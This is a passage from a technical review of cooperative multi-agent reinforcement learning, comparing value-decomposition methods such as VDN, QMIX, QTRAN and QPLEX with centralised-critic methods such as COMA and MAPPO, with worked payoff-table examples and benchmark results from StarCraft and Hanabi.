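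The left-right game works the same way. When its teammate moves at random, each agent does better to follow what it sees, so VDN trained on random moves would learn a policy with a return of 7, while the script gets 8.

QMIX did no better on Son and colleagues' table. It learned a value of about −8 for the best cell and for the other cells in its row and column, and about 0 everywhere else. If both agents rank action A last, monotonicity means the best cell can't have a higher value than the others in its row and column. The best common value for those five cells is then their average payoff, $(8 - 48)/5 = -8$.

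*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents the same table as a case where even the best possible monotone fit picks the wrong actions. That is incorrect for this table. A monotone mixer could give the corner its true value of 8 and every other cell −6, and both agents would then choose A. The squared errors of that fit add up to 288, compared with 320 for the fit that QMIX found and 400 for the one printed in *Weighted QMIX*. QMIX's training therefore settled on a worse fit than its mixer allows. The claim would be correct if the corner were worth 6 instead of 8. The fit that ranks A last would then have an error of 259, lower than that of any monotone fit that gets the corner right, so even a perfectly trained QMIX would miss the optimum.

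### QTRAN, weighted QMIX and QPLEX

Three well-known successors change how the team value relates to the agents' values, but each agent still chooses its actions using its own list of values.

**QTRAN** learns an unrestricted joint value $Q_{jt}$ alongside the sum of the agents' values, and no longer asks the two to agree everywhere. If $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the combination of the agents' favourites and $V$ is a correction that does not depend on the actions, training pushes towards

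$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) - Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } \mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{a}} \\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This guarantees that $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the best joint action. For any other joint action, $Q_{jt}$ is at most the sum plus $V$. The sum is largest at $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, where the sum plus $V$ equals $Q_{jt}$. On the table above, QTRAN's sum was 8.00 in the corner and about 6.1 in the cells beside it, whose true value is −12. Both agents still choose A despite this overestimate.

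Son and colleagues also tested QTRAN on a hunting game where two predators must catch the prey together and the team is penalised if one tries alone. With four predators and larger penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey, while the better of two QTRAN variants learned to hunt. QTRAN works less well in larger tasks. Its conditions hold only approximately in practice, because the loss penalises violations but doesn't prevent them, and Rashid and colleagues found this loss hard to optimise. In StarCraft, QTRAN barely beat agents that learned independently, even in fairly easy battles.

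**Weighted QMIX** keeps the monotone mixer but gives some errors less weight. One version gives full weight to the joint action that currently looks best, and the other to every joint action whose value the mixer underestimates. Both give a small weight $\alpha$ to the rest, so errors in the −12 cells no longer outweigh an error in the corner. Weighted QMIX proves that, with a small enough $\alpha$, both versions recover the best joint action for any table of values. The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state, and Marchesini and colleagues know of no extension to agents with a partial view.

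**QPLEX** splits each agent's value into the value of its favourite action, $V_i$, and a shortfall $A_i = Q_i - V_i$, which is zero for the favourite and negative for anything else. The team value is then, in simplified form,

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i V_i + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, A_i(h_i, a_i), \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

The multipliers $\lambda_i$ can depend on the whole joint action, so QPLEX can reproduce the table exactly. Let the $V_i$ add up to 8, and let B and C each have a shortfall of −1. When only one agent leaves A, its multiplier is 20 and the team value is $8 - 20 = -12$. When both leave, each multiplier is 4 and the team value is $8 - 4 - 4 = 0$. Both agents still prefer A. In theory, QPLEX can represent every team value that satisfies individual-global-max. Marchesini and colleagues show that the published implementations lose this generality, because they compute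 the multipliers from the global state, but the theory requires the joint history.

Mixers are still becoming more elaborate. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses continued fractions to represent interactions among any number of agents, with complexity that grows linearly with team size. The mixer represents these interactions too, and each agent chooses its actions using its own values and history.

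### Is the constraint needed at all?

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed QMIX's monotonicity constraint, letting the mixing weights take either sign. The architecture then no longer guarantees that the agents' highest-valued actions together form the best joint action. They point out that, with purely random exploration, an unconstrained mixer can fit a payoff table perfectly while the agents' highest-valued actions select the wrong cell. They found that this problem went away when the agents mostly took their highest-valued actions during training and explored only occasionally, as is standard.

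On a table like Son and colleagues', but with 12 in the corner, the unconstrained mixer learned every payoff correctly, and both agents ranked A first by a wide margin. Standard QMIX assigned the corner a value of −12. A second table had an alternative worth 10 in place of the zeros. Agents trained with the unconstrained mixer again chose the joint action worth 12, while those trained with QMIX chose the one worth 10.

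Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that learning moves away from the bad solutions. They treat learning as a smooth descent on the loss

$$L(\mathbf{q}) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{q})\,\big(y(\mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a}; \mathbf{q})\big)^2$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ now lists all the agents' values, $y$ is the true payoff and $\mu$ is the probability that the agents choose $\mathbf{a}$. They conclude that a perfect fit with the wrong favourites is an unstable saddle point, from which some direction leads further down. This can't be right as stated. $L$ is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is already at its minimum wherever the fit is perfect, and no direction leads down from there. The experimental result needs some other explanation.

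The unconstrained version also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN in difficult StarCraft battles and football drills. Unlike QMIX, in those tests it gave agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and used the joint action the team actually took next in its training target. It used that action because, without the constraint, combining each agent's preferred action may not give the best joint action. These two differences make it unclear how much of the gain came from dropping monotonicity. The results still show that a team can learn to act well using each agent's own ranking of its actions, without a guarantee that those rankings agree with the team value.

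### Choosing between equally good arrangements

The −12 table has a single best cell, but other tasks have several, so the agents need a convention for choosing the same one. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies this with the *permutation game*. Each of $n$ agents picks a number from 1 to $n$, and the team earns 1 if all the numbers differ and 0 otherwise. Two agents can win in two ways, (1, 2) and (2, 1), while four agents can win with 24 of their 256 joint actions.

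No method that satisfies individual-global-max can represent these payoffs, even for two agents. If agent 1 values number 1 above number 2, then (2, 1) can't be a best joint action, although it earns as much as (1, 2). If neither agent has a preference, the mixer receives the same inputs for all four joint actions and must give them the same value.

The best additive fit is 0.5 in every cell, which leaves both agents indifferent between their actions. A monotone mixer can do slightly better by favouring one winning arrangement. *Weighted QMIX* works out the fit for a game that differs only in the labels on one agent's actions. One winning arrangement gets its true value of 1, and the other three cells, including the second winning arrangement, get 1/3. Swapping the two arrangements gives an equally good fit.

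Separate policies trained by policy gradient have no such difficulty, because they don't have to represent the payoffs of arrangements that they never use. Suppose that agent 1 picks number 1 with probability $p$ and agent 2 does so with probability $q$. The expected return is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

and its slope in $p$ is $1 - 2q$. If agent 2 leans even slightly towards number 2, so that $q$ is below one half, agent 1 does better by leaning towards number 1. That in turn gives agent 2 more reason to pick number 2, and the two of them end up at (1, 2). Had the initial lean gone the other way, they would have ended up at (2, 1). Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies can reach an optimum in this way. In the four-agent game, each of their training runs settled on just one of the 24 arrangements.

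By the end of training, the choice between the arrangements is fixed in the weights. Agent 1 always picks number 1, without considering (2, 1) or needing any information about agent 2.

The agents need some way to differ. If they share one policy and receive the same input, the best possible return is $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds one half. Adding each agent's index to its input solves the problem and also helps in larger tasks. In the StarCraft battle of five marines against six, a shared policy won 35% of the time without the index and 89% with it.

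Value decomposition can work better in practice than the proof suggests. When Fu and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on the agents' own mostly greedy choices instead of on all cells equally, each method learned a value of about 1 for one winning arrangement, which is all the agents need. The values of the other cells were arbitrary. But these methods failed in a longer version of the game, where two agents have to cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions and one has to give way. Separate policies, and shared policies with an index, reached the best possible score of −0.48, while QMIX scored −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48. With separate policies, agent 1 always crossed first.

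*Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (2022), by the same team, reports that policies with an index did as well as VDN or better in the card game Hanabi for every number of players from two to five.

### A ranking is all that an agent keeps

In both VDN and QMIX, the team's joint behaviour enters the computation through the loss. The error $\delta$ compares the outcome of a joint action with a team value, and the best next joint action sets the target. After training, the agents use neither $\delta$ nor the team value. Doubling all of a trained agent's values, or adding a different constant to them after each history, would not change its behaviour, which depends only on how it ranks its own actions.

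That ranking reflects how the teammates behaved during training, as the −12 table shows, but the agent doesn't need to represent them to use it. A recurrent network might well keep track of a teammate anyway if that helped it rank its own actions, and we can't tell from the loss or the mixer whether it does.

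## What does a centralised critic teach agents that never see it?

In actor-critic methods, which have no mixing network, the critic can take in everything the team observed. In theory, agents trained with such a centralised critic coordinate no better than agents with separate critics that receive only local information, although a centralised critic often helps in practice.

### MADDPG and COMA

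Two methods from 2017 made centralised critics popular. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, suits continuous actions, such as how hard to push. Each agent has a policy $\mu_i$ that outputs one definite action, and a critic of its own that takes in every agent's observations and actions. The training program works out how the critic's estimate would change if agent $i$'s action changed slightly, and adjusts the policy accordingly:

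$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a})\big]$$

So the agent's network receives a direction in which to move its action, with one number for each dimension of the action.

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) suits discrete actions and a shared reward. Its single critic estimates the value of a joint action. COMA compares that value with what the team could have expected if agent $i$ had drawn its action afresh from its policy and its teammates had acted just as they did:

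$$A_i = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s,(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

$\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. If two stalkers win a fight and a third stalker's action makes no difference, the third stalker's advantage is zero, however high the return is.

### How MAPPO changes a policy

MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) adapts PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the actor and the critic, $V$, are separate networks and only the critic receives team-wide information. Agents with the same kinds of observations and actions usually share both networks.

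*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested independent PPO (IPPO), which is the same algorithm as PPO with a centralised critic, except that its critic receives only the agent's local observations. Comparing the two therefore comes close to isolating what centralisation adds.

Training proceeds in rounds. The team first plays a batch of episodes with its current policies. For every time step, the program then computes how much better things went than the critic had estimated:

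$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic's estimate was 7, the team then earned 1 and the next estimate is 8, $\delta_t$ is 2 (with no discounting). The advantage adds up these surprises, giving less weight to later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, only the first surprise counts. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later estimates cancel out, so the advantage is the team's actual return minus $V(s_t)$.

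Next, the program adjusts the actor. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability that the adjusted policy gives to the agent's recorded action, divided by the probability that the action had when the team played the batch. MAPPO maximises the average, over agents and time steps, of

$$\min\Big(\rho_i \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\Big)$$

plus a small bonus for keeping the policy random. The *clip* function holds $\rho_i$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a stalker had a 20% chance of retreating when it did so. If the advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising that chance to 24% and no further. If the advantage is negative, it rewards lowering it to 16%.

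Clipping lets the program reuse a batch several times without moving the policy too far from the one that produced the data. In a team, it may also help by keeping teammates from changing too quickly for each other to adapt. Yu and colleagues suggest this is why MAPPO did best with $\epsilon$ below 0.2 and, on hard tasks, at most ten passes over each batch. But the limit applies to each agent separately, so if five agents each make their action 1.2 times as likely, their joint action becomes about 2.5 times as likely.

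Finally, the program trains the critic to predict the returns in the batch, with a similar limit on how far its estimates can move.

### One number per action

As long as clipping doesn't come into play, the gradient for one recorded action is

$$\rho_i\, \hat{A}\; \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The last factor is the change to the agent's weights that would make the action more likely, and it depends only on the agent's own history, action and weights. The critic enters only through $\hat{A}$, a single number whose sign and size determine whether the action becomes more or less likely and by how much. The critic's input may have included the position of an enemy that the stalker could not see, but the stalker's network receives only this number.

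If the critic's input is the same for every agent, the advantage estimate $\hat{A}$ is also the same, because the agents share the reward. When one of three stalkers blunders, all three get the same negative advantage. The blunder coincides with low advantages more often than the other two stalkers' actions do, but this only becomes clear over many episodes. In QMIX, the mixing network can at least give the agents different shares of the error.

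### Averaging over what an agent cannot see

In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved that a centralised critic and a local one give an agent the same gradient on average. The proof concerns a plain actor-critic method in which the critic's action value scales the gradient directly. The centralised critic, $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$, takes all the agents' histories and actions as input, while the local critic, $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, takes only agent $i$'s. Both estimate the whole team's return.

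In the left-right game, suppose agent 1 always goes to the correct side, and agent 2 has just received the signal "left", which is right 70% of the time. If agent 2 goes left, a centralised critic that receives both observations outputs 10 when the signal was right and 0 when it was wrong. Agent 2 can't tell these cases apart, so training uses both values to adjust the same response to the same signal, and they average 7. A local critic learns the value 7 directly. If agent 2 goes right, the average is 3 under either critic.

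In general, the argument has three steps:

1. The factor $\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ depends only on what agent $i$ observed and did. All the experience in which agent $i$ had the same history and took the same action therefore shares this factor.
2. Within such a group, the centralised critic's values differ only because the teammates' histories and actions differ. The expected gradient depends on the average of those values.
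3. That average is the local value: $Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i\big]$.

Written out, with constants omitted:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla\log\pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i\big]\,\nabla\log\pi_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i\big]$$

Kraemer and Banerjee's rehearsal algorithm does this same marginalising explicitly. A local critic does it while learning its values, whereas with a centralised critic it happens as the policy updates accumulate.

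Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action, as COMA and MAPPO do, doesn't change the expected gradient. The probabilities of an agent's actions always add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla\log\pi_i$ over those actions is zero, and multiplying it by such a baseline still gives zero.

The theorem assumes that both critics have converged to the true values of the current policies, and that the data come from those policies. The 2021 proof also cuts histories to a fixed length, a restriction that *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) removes. The result covers critics that receive histories, with or without the state, but a critic that receives only the state can bias the gradient.

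Real training doesn't meet these assumptions. The policies change after every batch, so the critics are always somewhat out of date, and two critics can be wrong in different ways. MADDPG also learns from stored episodes in which the teammates followed earlier policies. In MAPPO, the effect of a wrong critic depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic is only a baseline, so even a very bad one leaves the expected gradient unchanged before clipping. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used 0.95, so some of the critic's errors affect the expected gradient.

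### The Climb game

A classic payoff table, the Climb game, makes the theorem concrete:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. A local critic for agent 1 learns the average of each row:

- A is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3
- B is worth (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 ≈ −7.7
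- C is worth (0 + 6 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.7

A centralised critic learns all nine payoffs correctly, including the 11. But when agent 1 plays A, the critic scales its gradient by 11, −30 or 0, each a third of the time, which again averages −6.3. Agent 1 moves towards C under either critic. Agent 2 does too, since its three actions average about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7.

COMA's comparison with alternative actions doesn't help. When agent 1 plays A, COMA's advantage is 17.3 if agent 2 also played A, −24.3 if it played B and −1.7 if it played C. These three values average −2.9, exactly the advantage a local critic gives when its baseline is the table's average payoff, −3.4.

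If agent 2 divides its remaining choices equally between B and C, it would have to play A about 65% of the time before A became agent 1's best action. Neither agent has any reason to play A that often on its own. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, Lyu and colleagues found that both agents settled on C, for a payoff of 5, while a single controller choosing both actions always found the payoff of 11.

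C and C isn't stable, because agent 2 could raise the payoff to 6 by switching to B, and agent 1 could then raise it to 7 by doing the same. An exact gradient should eventually lead them to that 7, which is still short of the possible 11, though the gradient becomes very weak once both agents almost always play C.

### Separate steps make one joint step

Agents can improve their joint behaviour without a centralised critic. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) showed that when agents with separate policies each follow the gradient of the shared return, their combined steps equal one gradient step on the joint policy.

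This follows from the product form of the joint policy. The logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sum_i \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Only one term of the sum contains agent $i$'s weights. The gradient of the team's expected return $J$ with respect to everyone's weights is therefore just a list of the agents' own gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \big(\nabla_{\theta_1} J,\; \nabla_{\theta_2} J,\; \dots,\; \nabla_{\theta_n} J\big)$$

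To estimate its own entry, an agent needs its own history, its own actions and the team's return. If all the agents use the same episodes and the same step size, the team moves exactly as it would if one central program had computed the whole gradient. (PPO departs from this somewhat, because it clips each agent's changes separately and reuses its data.)

Training therefore optimises the joint behaviour even when no part of the training program receives all the observations. The agents act in the same episodes and learn from the same return, which is enough for them to settle on a convention, as the agents with separate policies did in the permutation game.

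But this kind of optimisation is hill climbing. In the Climb game, a planner would instead compare all nine joint actions and choose the one with the payoff of 11. A trained centralised critic holds values for the same nine joint actions, but no step of the algorithm searches them for the best one. The critic evaluates what the current policies do, and each policy adapts to its teammates' average behaviour. Pareto Actor-Critic replaces that average with the teammates' most helpful response, which makes use of the critic's joint information.

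### Independent PPO against MAPPO

Experiments comparing IPPO with MAPPO have given conflicting results. These are median win rates, in percent, on five SMAC maps:

| Map | IPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | MAPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
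| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| 3m | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues took their MAPPO figures from another group's benchmark. They also replaced the local critics in their own program with critics that received the full state, and the agents did substantially worse on several hard maps.

The two papers' results most likely differ because their critics received different inputs. SMAC's global state describes every unit on the map but leaves out details specific to one agent, such as which actions it can currently take and how far it is from each enemy. Critics that receive this state instead of the agent's observation lack information that IPPO's critics have. When Yu and colleagues tried several inputs, the plain global state did poorly on harder maps, and joining all the agents' observations did worse, especially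 in large teams. Combining the global state with the agent's own observation worked well, and the table shows a version of that. Implementation matters too, since IPPO's result on corridor rose from 80 to 98.4 between the two papers.

Across the 23 maps Yu and colleagues tested, with six training runs per method, MAPPO and IPPO usually finished within a few points of each other. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the standard deviation between runs was 34 points for MAPPO and 19 for IPPO, so a 1.6-point difference is too small to show that either is better. The clearest gap was in a battle of 27 marines against 30, where MAPPO won 93.8% of games and IPPO won 69.5%.

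In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, the gap depended on the number of players. Averaged over at least three runs, the scores were:

| Players | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 |

More recent evidence mostly favours MAPPO. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained MAPPO and IPPO ten times on each of 32 tasks, tuning them for each task and giving every agent its own weights. The median difference in return favoured MAPPO on 29 tasks, including all the MPE and MaBrax tasks and 11 of the 12 SMAX battles, though many of the differences were small. In two-player Hanabi, one of the three exceptions, IPPO was 1.3 points ahead, the same direction as in Yu and colleagues' results. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) also reports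 that MAPPO learned faster than independent learners in a board game and kept a higher return.

IPPO's good results depend on clipping. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed it from both the policy and the critic, the agents did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not compensate. Earlier independent learners may therefore have failed because their policies changed too abruptly, rather than because their critics were local.

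### Easier values, noisier updates

If both critics give the same expected gradient, the usual argument for a centralised one is that its values are easier to learn. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, pickles with vodka give 1, and the other two combinations give 0. A centralised critic can learn each of the four rewards from one sample. A local critic for the agent that chooses the food receives 3 for cereal on some days and 0 on others, so it has to learn the average. If the other agent starts to choose milk more often, that average changes and the local critic has to relearn it.

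The cost comes when the critic is used to update the policy. If both agents choose at random, a fully trained local critic gives cereal a value of 1.5 every time. The centralised critic gives 3 or 0 depending on the drink, so the same average comes with a variance of 2.25. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with converged critics, the gradient from a centralised critic is always at least as noisy as the gradient from a local one. For a given history and action of agent $i$, the extra noise comes from

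$$\text{Var}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big]$$

which is how much the joint value varies with the things agent $i$ can't see. The averaging has to happen somewhere. A local critic makes value learning harder, and a centralised one makes policy learning noisier.

The noise can change what a team learns. In the two-door tiger problem, Lyu and colleagues trained agents 20 times with each kind of critic. Agents with local critics did better, while those with a centralised critic learned to skip listening and open an agreed door at the first step. In this version of the game, the team gets 20 for opening the treasure's door together, −50 for opening the tiger's door together and −100 for opening different doors. Opening an agreed door without listening therefore earns −15 on average, but it avoids the −100.

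Centralised critics were also less reliable in three navigation tasks where agents have to avoid collisions, and they fell behind in a pursuit task as the grid grew. On most of the other tasks, including SMAC, the two kinds of critic did about equally well. Neither solved a box-pushing task in which two agents must push together. The reward was 100 for a distant target and 10 for a nearby one, and agents trained with either kind of critic settled for the 10.

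The variance theorem doesn't carry over directly to MAPPO, which helps explain why MAPPO's results look better. MAPPO's critic estimates the value of a situation without taking actions as input. In a one-step game without observations, such as the Climb game, there is only one situation, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same algorithm. In longer tasks, both use the rewards the team received, so both are exposed to the randomness of teammates' actions. In these tasks, a centralised critic can *remove* noise by accounting for luck.

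For example, suppose both agents in the left-right game already follow what they see. A local critic for agent 2 estimates 7, so agent 2's advantage is 3 when the signal was right and −7 when it was wrong, though it acted sensibly both times. A centralised critic that receives both observations estimates 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the advantage is zero in both and agent 2's policy does not change.

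Something similar probably happens in Hanabi, where the only extra information Yu and colleagues gave MAPPO's critic was the player's own cards. With those cards, the critic can distinguish a good position from a bad one that looks identical to the player, so the advantage depends less on the luck of the deal. The player still has to choose its actions without knowing its cards.

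## What is left in an agent of the global state it was trained with?

A trained agent has no copy of the global state and no way to look it up. It keeps only the effect that the state had on its weights. In the simplest case, the agent values an action by how well it turned out on average across all the hidden situations that came with the same local history.

### One signal, several values

The left-right game shows what goes into that average. Suppose agent 2's signal says "left", so left is correct with probability 0.7. As before, going left is worth 7 if agent 1 follows what it sees. If agent 1 always goes left, they meet every time, and going left is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Agent 2's full set of values is:

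| Agent 1's policy | Signal "left": go left | Signal "left": go right | Signal "right": go left | Signal "right": go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the correct side | **7** | 3 | 3 | **7** |
| Always left | **8.8** | 0 | **7.2** | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | **7.2** | 0 | **8.8** |
| Goes to the wrong side | 1.8 | **4.2** | **4.2** | 1.8 |

Every entry comes from the same formula, where $s$ is the correct side:

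$$Q_2(h_2, a_2) = \sum_s P(s \mid h_2) \sum_{a_1} \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\, R(s, a_1, a_2)$$

The first factor describes the world and the second describes agent 1. Lyu and colleagues include this dependence in their definitions, where even an agent's expected immediate reward after a given history has a superscript for the team's policies.

After training, agent 2 keeps the result of the sum but not its terms. If it trained with an agent 1 that always went left, then after a left signal its network outputs 8.8 for going left and 0 for going right. Those numbers don't separate the evidence about the correct side from agent 1's habits, and agent 2 stores no description of agent 1 that could be revised. If a teammate that always goes right replaced agent 1, agent 2 would still value going left at 8.8, though going left would now earn 0.

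Agent 2's behaviour shows only some of this. After a left signal, it goes left whether it trained with a follower or with the "always left" script. After a right signal, only the agent that trained with the script still goes left.

In longer tasks, the teammate's policy also affects the first factor, because what agent 2 can infer from agent 1's movements depends on how agent 1 usually behaves. So whatever the weights encode about the hidden state may be accurate only with the original teammates.

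### Two states that look the same

An agent that can't tell two states apart must respond to both the same way. Hong, Jin and Tang (2022), in *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a local observation *insufficient* if the global state can change while the observation stays the same. They call a decomposition of the team value *lossy* if, in some state, the agents' highest-valued actions differ from the team's best joint action.

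The proof that lossy decompositions exist uses two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that give every agent the same local history. Each agent's highest-valued action is therefore the same in both states. If the decomposition were lossless, the resulting joint action would have to be the best in both. When the best joint actions differ, the agents must choose a suboptimal joint action in at least one of the states.

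Many hidden differences in the state don't change the best joint action, so Hong and colleagues go too far in treating this as impossible in practice. A stalker that can't see a distant zealot loses nothing if it should retreat either way. In the left-right game, the hidden difference does matter, even if only one of the two agents lacks the information. A team that saw the state would earn 10, while separate agents earn at most 8 whatever the training method.

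Hong and colleagues also argue that the errors accumulate, because each training target contains an estimate from one step later. If $e_t$ is the error that the decomposition introduces at step $t$, the total is

$$e_t + \gamma e_{t+1} + \gamma^2 e_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.1 at each of 50 steps, the discounted sum is about 4. But the errors only add up this way if they have the same sign. An agent whose value is the correct average over the states it can't distinguish will overestimate some of them and underestimate others, and these errors average to zero. Accumulation is a more serious concern when the mixer can't represent even the correct average, as can happen with QMIX.

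### What the state can do inside QMIX's mixer

As explained earlier, the global state that QMIX's mixing network receives can't change which joint action has the highest team value. The proof by Marchesini and colleagues has three steps:

1. Fix the joint history $\mathbf{h}$. This fixes each agent's list of values, and so the combination of their highest-valued actions, $\mathbf{a}^*$.
2. In every state $s$, the mixer's weights are non-negative, so $Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}^*) \ge Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$ for any other joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
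3. An inequality that holds in every state also holds for an average over states, whatever the weighting. It therefore holds for the average that matters to a team that can't see the state:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}^*)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\big]$$

Without the constraint on the weights, the second step would fail. In the left-right game, an unconstrained team value would be 10 for "both left" when left is correct and 10 for "both right" when right is correct, but agent 2 could not act on that.

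The proof takes the agents' values as given, but the state still influences what those values become, as Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that half of all battles contain an extra enemy that lowers the return by 4 whatever the stalkers do. A mixer with access to the state can include the −4 in its offset for those battles. Without the state, the best it can do is subtract 2 in every battle, which leaves its estimate 2 too high or 2 too low each time. The stalkers should still end up with the same ranking of actions, but without the state they have to learn it from noisier updates.

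The state also affects the mixer's slopes, so when the mixer can't fit every joint value, the state can change how the agents rank their actions.

### Noise and zeros in place of the state

To find out how much the state contributes, Marchesini and colleagues replaced it with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with a list of zeros. They used SMACLite, a lightweight imitation of SMAC in which a return of 20 corresponds to victory, and trained each method ten times. On the map 5s10z, where both sides have five stalkers and ten zealots, the average returns were:

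| Mixer's extra input | QMIX, original settings | QMIX, retuned | QPLEX, original settings | QPLEX, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global state | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 16.4 ± 2.4 | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| Random noise | 9.2 ± 0.8 | 14.5 ± 1.4 | 16.4 ± 0.6 | 18.0 ± 0.6 |
| Zeros | 8.0 ± 0.2 | 14.7 ± 0.1 | 17.1 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.8 |

QMIX lost between 40% and 50% of its return without the state when it kept the learning settings chosen for the version that uses the state. Most of that loss was due to tuning, since choosing settings for the new inputs reduced the gap to about one point. QPLEX did better without the state, although its results with the state vary so much that the lead is uncertain.

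These retuned figures are for one map. On two others, with the original settings, QMIX lost about 4 to 5 points without the state and QPLEX about 2 to 4. DuelMIX, the researchers' own method, lost at most 1.6 points on any of the three maps, even without retuning.

The agents of a QPLEX team trained with zeros in place of the global state got no information about that state through the mixer. Whatever they learned about enemies out of view came from their own histories and the team's rewards.

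The original QMIX experiments had suggested the opposite. In battles between mixed groups of stalkers and zealots, a version of QMIX whose mixing weights did not depend on the state did only about as well as VDN or slightly better, and fell short of the full method. The experiments also tested VDN with a state-dependent offset. With three stalkers and five zealots on each side, the full QMIX team learned to block the enemy's zealots with its own while its stalkers fired from a safe distance, but the VDN team with the offset did not learn to protect its stalkers.

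That ablation removed both the state information and the hypernetworks that generate the mixing weights, whereas the version with zeros keeps the hypernetworks. The retuned comparison is better evidence about the state itself, but one map is not enough to show that the state is generally unnecessary.

MAPPO presents a similar puzzle, because it won less often when its critic's input contained redundant entries. Yu and colleagues removed these entries to get the MAPPO win rates given earlier. With them left in, the win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z was 63.3% instead of 84.4%, well below IPPO's, and with less training it was 18.8% instead of 75.0%. Results varied a lot between runs, but the longer input also did worse in the battle of 27 marines against 30, with 85.9% instead of 93.8%. Removing duplicates takes no information away, so if these gaps are real, they come from how easily the critic learns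 from its input.

### A critic that sees only the state

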